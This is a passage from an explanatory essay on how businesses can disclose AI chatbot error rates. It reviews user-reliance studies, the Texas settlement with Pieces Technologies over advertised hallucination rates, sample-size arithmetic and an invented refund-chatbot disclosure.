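Article 13 of the AI Act comes closer to this. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and the known circumstances in which using the system could cause harm. But the instructions are written for the organisation that uses the system, not for its customers. An ordinary refund chatbot is not high-risk, and even for high-risk systems these duties won't apply before December 2027.

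### What a general warning changes

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a general disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They asked 400 people either to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test or to estimate quantities in pictures. Each participant answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer telling them not to rely on it without checking. Others saw it with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or got an explanation that did not give the answer.

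These measures reduced over-reliance, meaning people followed less of the bad advice. But the measures generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to follow the advice when it is right. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

A warning can make people more careful but less accurate if it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, so people who accept every answer end up with 80 right. After a general warning, they reject 20 answers at random, 16 of them right and 4 wrong, and work those questions out themselves with 50% accuracy. They now have 64 + 10 = 74 right answers. If the warning had instead helped them reject 15 wrong answers and only 5 right ones, they would have had 75 + 10 = 85.

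Showing sources seems to help more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. When it also gave sources, they relied less on its wrong answers. Air Canada's chatbot also gave Moffatt a link to a source, but a bereaved customer who has just read a clear answer has little reason to open it.

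### Stated uncertainty and confidence scores

A warning can also be part of the answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answer began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often, had less confidence in it and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, they also appeared to follow fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

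This only works if the system sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and language models often don't. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a company shouldn't assume that its own is. It also can't count on the model to add cautions by itself. Sharma and colleagues (2025) put medical questions to models released over several years and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

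*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's confidence in its answers with users' trust in them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this is often a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. The researchers showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

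The study measured two gaps between people and the models. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. If a model is 60% confident on average and its users are 80% confident, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who is 80% confident in every answer can't tell which ones are wrong, even if 80% of the answers are right.

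People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so that doubtful answers were worded as doubtful.

This is probably the most useful of these results for a business, because it suggests that much of users' misplaced trust comes from how the answer sounds, which a developer can change. But the study used quiz questions and models that are now old, and it measured what people believed about the answers rather than what they did with them. A model can also assign a high internal probability to a wrong answer that comes from an outdated document.

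Showing an AI's confidence as a number has had mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. When the AI showed its confidence, people's trust matched its reliability more closely, but their final predictions were no more accurate. They seem to have known little that the AI didn't, so even when they rightly doubted it, they had no better answer. But a customer who doubts the refund deadline an AI gives her can look it up or ask someone.

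People in all these experiments were paying attention to a task, often with the warning right in front of them. The effects could be much smaller in daily use, where a customer who has seen the same notice under a chat window fifty times may no longer read it.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

A company that tells users how often its system fails needs evidence for the number. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same number.

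In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies. His office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on them. If it advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it.

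Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes the hallucination rate it advertised was accurate. It complained that Paxton's press release had misrepresented the agreement. Healthcare Dive reports that the company also pointed out that the settlement was not financial. The agreement runs for five years, though Texas can end it after one. No court decided whether the advertised rate was accurate, so the settlement doesn't prove that it was false.

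The size of the claim can still be compared with the evidence it would need. By the 3/n rule for a clean test, the number of outputs has to be about

n = 3 / (1/100,000) = 300,000

Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent, representative summaries and find no severe errors before Pieces could claim, with 95% confidence, a severe error rate below one in 100,000. If each check took five minutes, the work would take 25,000 hours, or a year for about 14 people. A single severe error would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 100,000, and reviewers would have to check roughly another 174,000 summaries without finding a second one to bring the limit back to one in 100,000. If reviewers caught only half of the severe errors, the initial check would have to cover 600,000 summaries.

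A test of 300,000 summaries would be possible for Pieces, which had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million. The test would cover less than 6% of them. But a more typical test of 1,000 summaries with no severe errors would support only an upper limit of 300 severe errors per 100,000 summaries, which is 300 times the advertised rate.

The definitions matter as much as the sample. A hospital that knows only the headline rate can't tell what share of hallucinations count as severe, or whether the rate is per summary or per statement. If one hallucination in a hundred is severe, a severe rate of one in 100,000 means a total rate of one in 1,000. If the rate is one severe error per 100,000 statements and each summary contains 50 statements, about one summary in 2,000 has a severe error, assuming the errors fall in different summaries. Across 5.4 million summaries, that makes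 2,700 severe errors, compared with 54 if the rate is per summary.

In large experiments, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people trusted a model more when they were told it was more accurate, though this effect changed once they had seen how well the model performed. But hospital staff would rarely see enough severe errors to tell whether a rate as low as the one Pieces advertised was right.

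### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose an invented shop has a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. It could publish a page with these details and link to it from the chat window:

| What to disclose | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Tested use | Questions in English about refunds for goods bought on our website |
| Version and date | Version 4.2, tested 5–9 October 2026 |
| What counts as an error | Any answer that could cost a customer money or make them miss a deadline, including by leaving something out |
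| Sample | 600 questions chosen at random from those customers asked in September; two refunds staff checked each answer against our policy |
| Error rate | 12 of 600, or 2%; the true rate is probably between 1% and 3.5% |
| Known weak areas | Gifts, where 7 of 40 answers were wrong; we did not test questions about other sellers' goods |
| A person to ask | Press "Talk to staff" at any time, or phone between 8 am and 8 pm |

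Each entry prevents a particular misunderstanding. Without the tested use, a customer who bought from another seller might think the 2% applied to her. The version and date show whether the test is out of date. The definition of an error includes leaving out a deadline, because a shop could otherwise get a better score by not counting such omissions. The sample shows that the questions came from customers and that people marked the answers. The range keeps readers from treating 2% as exact.

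Customers need to know which topics the system often gets wrong. Its overall error rate was 2%, but about one answer in six about gifts was wrong, compared with 5 of the 560 answers on other topics, or less than 1%. Someone returning a present therefore has good reason to call the shop, much more than someone returning a kettle she bought herself, but neither could tell this from the overall rate.

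Most customers won't open that page, so the chat window needs a shorter version:

> You're chatting with an AI assistant. It can answer questions about refunds for things you bought on our website. In our October test, about 2 answers in 100 were wrong. It often made mistakes about gifts, so our staff now answer those questions. Before you send anything back, check the deadline on your order page. If the assistant gave you a later deadline, we'll honour it. Press "Talk to staff" to reach a person.

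The opening sentence is the kind of notice that Article 50 requires. The rest tells the customer what to check and where, which is more useful than telling her to double-check everything. The shop also promises to honour a wrong deadline, so she doesn't pay for the chatbot's mistake the way Moffatt at first did. If 2% of answers were wrong and each wrong answer cost the shop $30 on average, the promise would cost about 60 cents per question. If that is too expensive, the shop has a reason to improve the chatbot.

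Sending gift questions to staff is a form of abstention and is better than a warning alone. The Hamm court thought Aesthetify should have prevented a foreseeable error that was easy to fix. A shop that disclosed a weakness without fixing it would show that it knew about the problem, which could count against it in a similar case.

Once staff handle the gift questions, the shop needs to test a new random sample of the questions the chatbot still answers before it advertises the lower error rate. It removed the gift questions because the chatbot had done badly on them, which may have been partly chance, so the remaining 5 errors in 560 may slightly understate the chatbot's error rate.

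It should also test whether the notice works. The shop could recruit 400 people to handle an imaginary return, show half of them the notice, and have the chatbot give everyone a wrong deadline. If 50 of the 200 who saw the notice checked the order page, against 40 of the 200 who didn't, the difference would be 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8, which is too uncertain to justify keeping the notice. A larger test would measure the difference more precisely. The shop should also include some returns with a correct deadline, to see whether the notice makes people doubt correct answers too.
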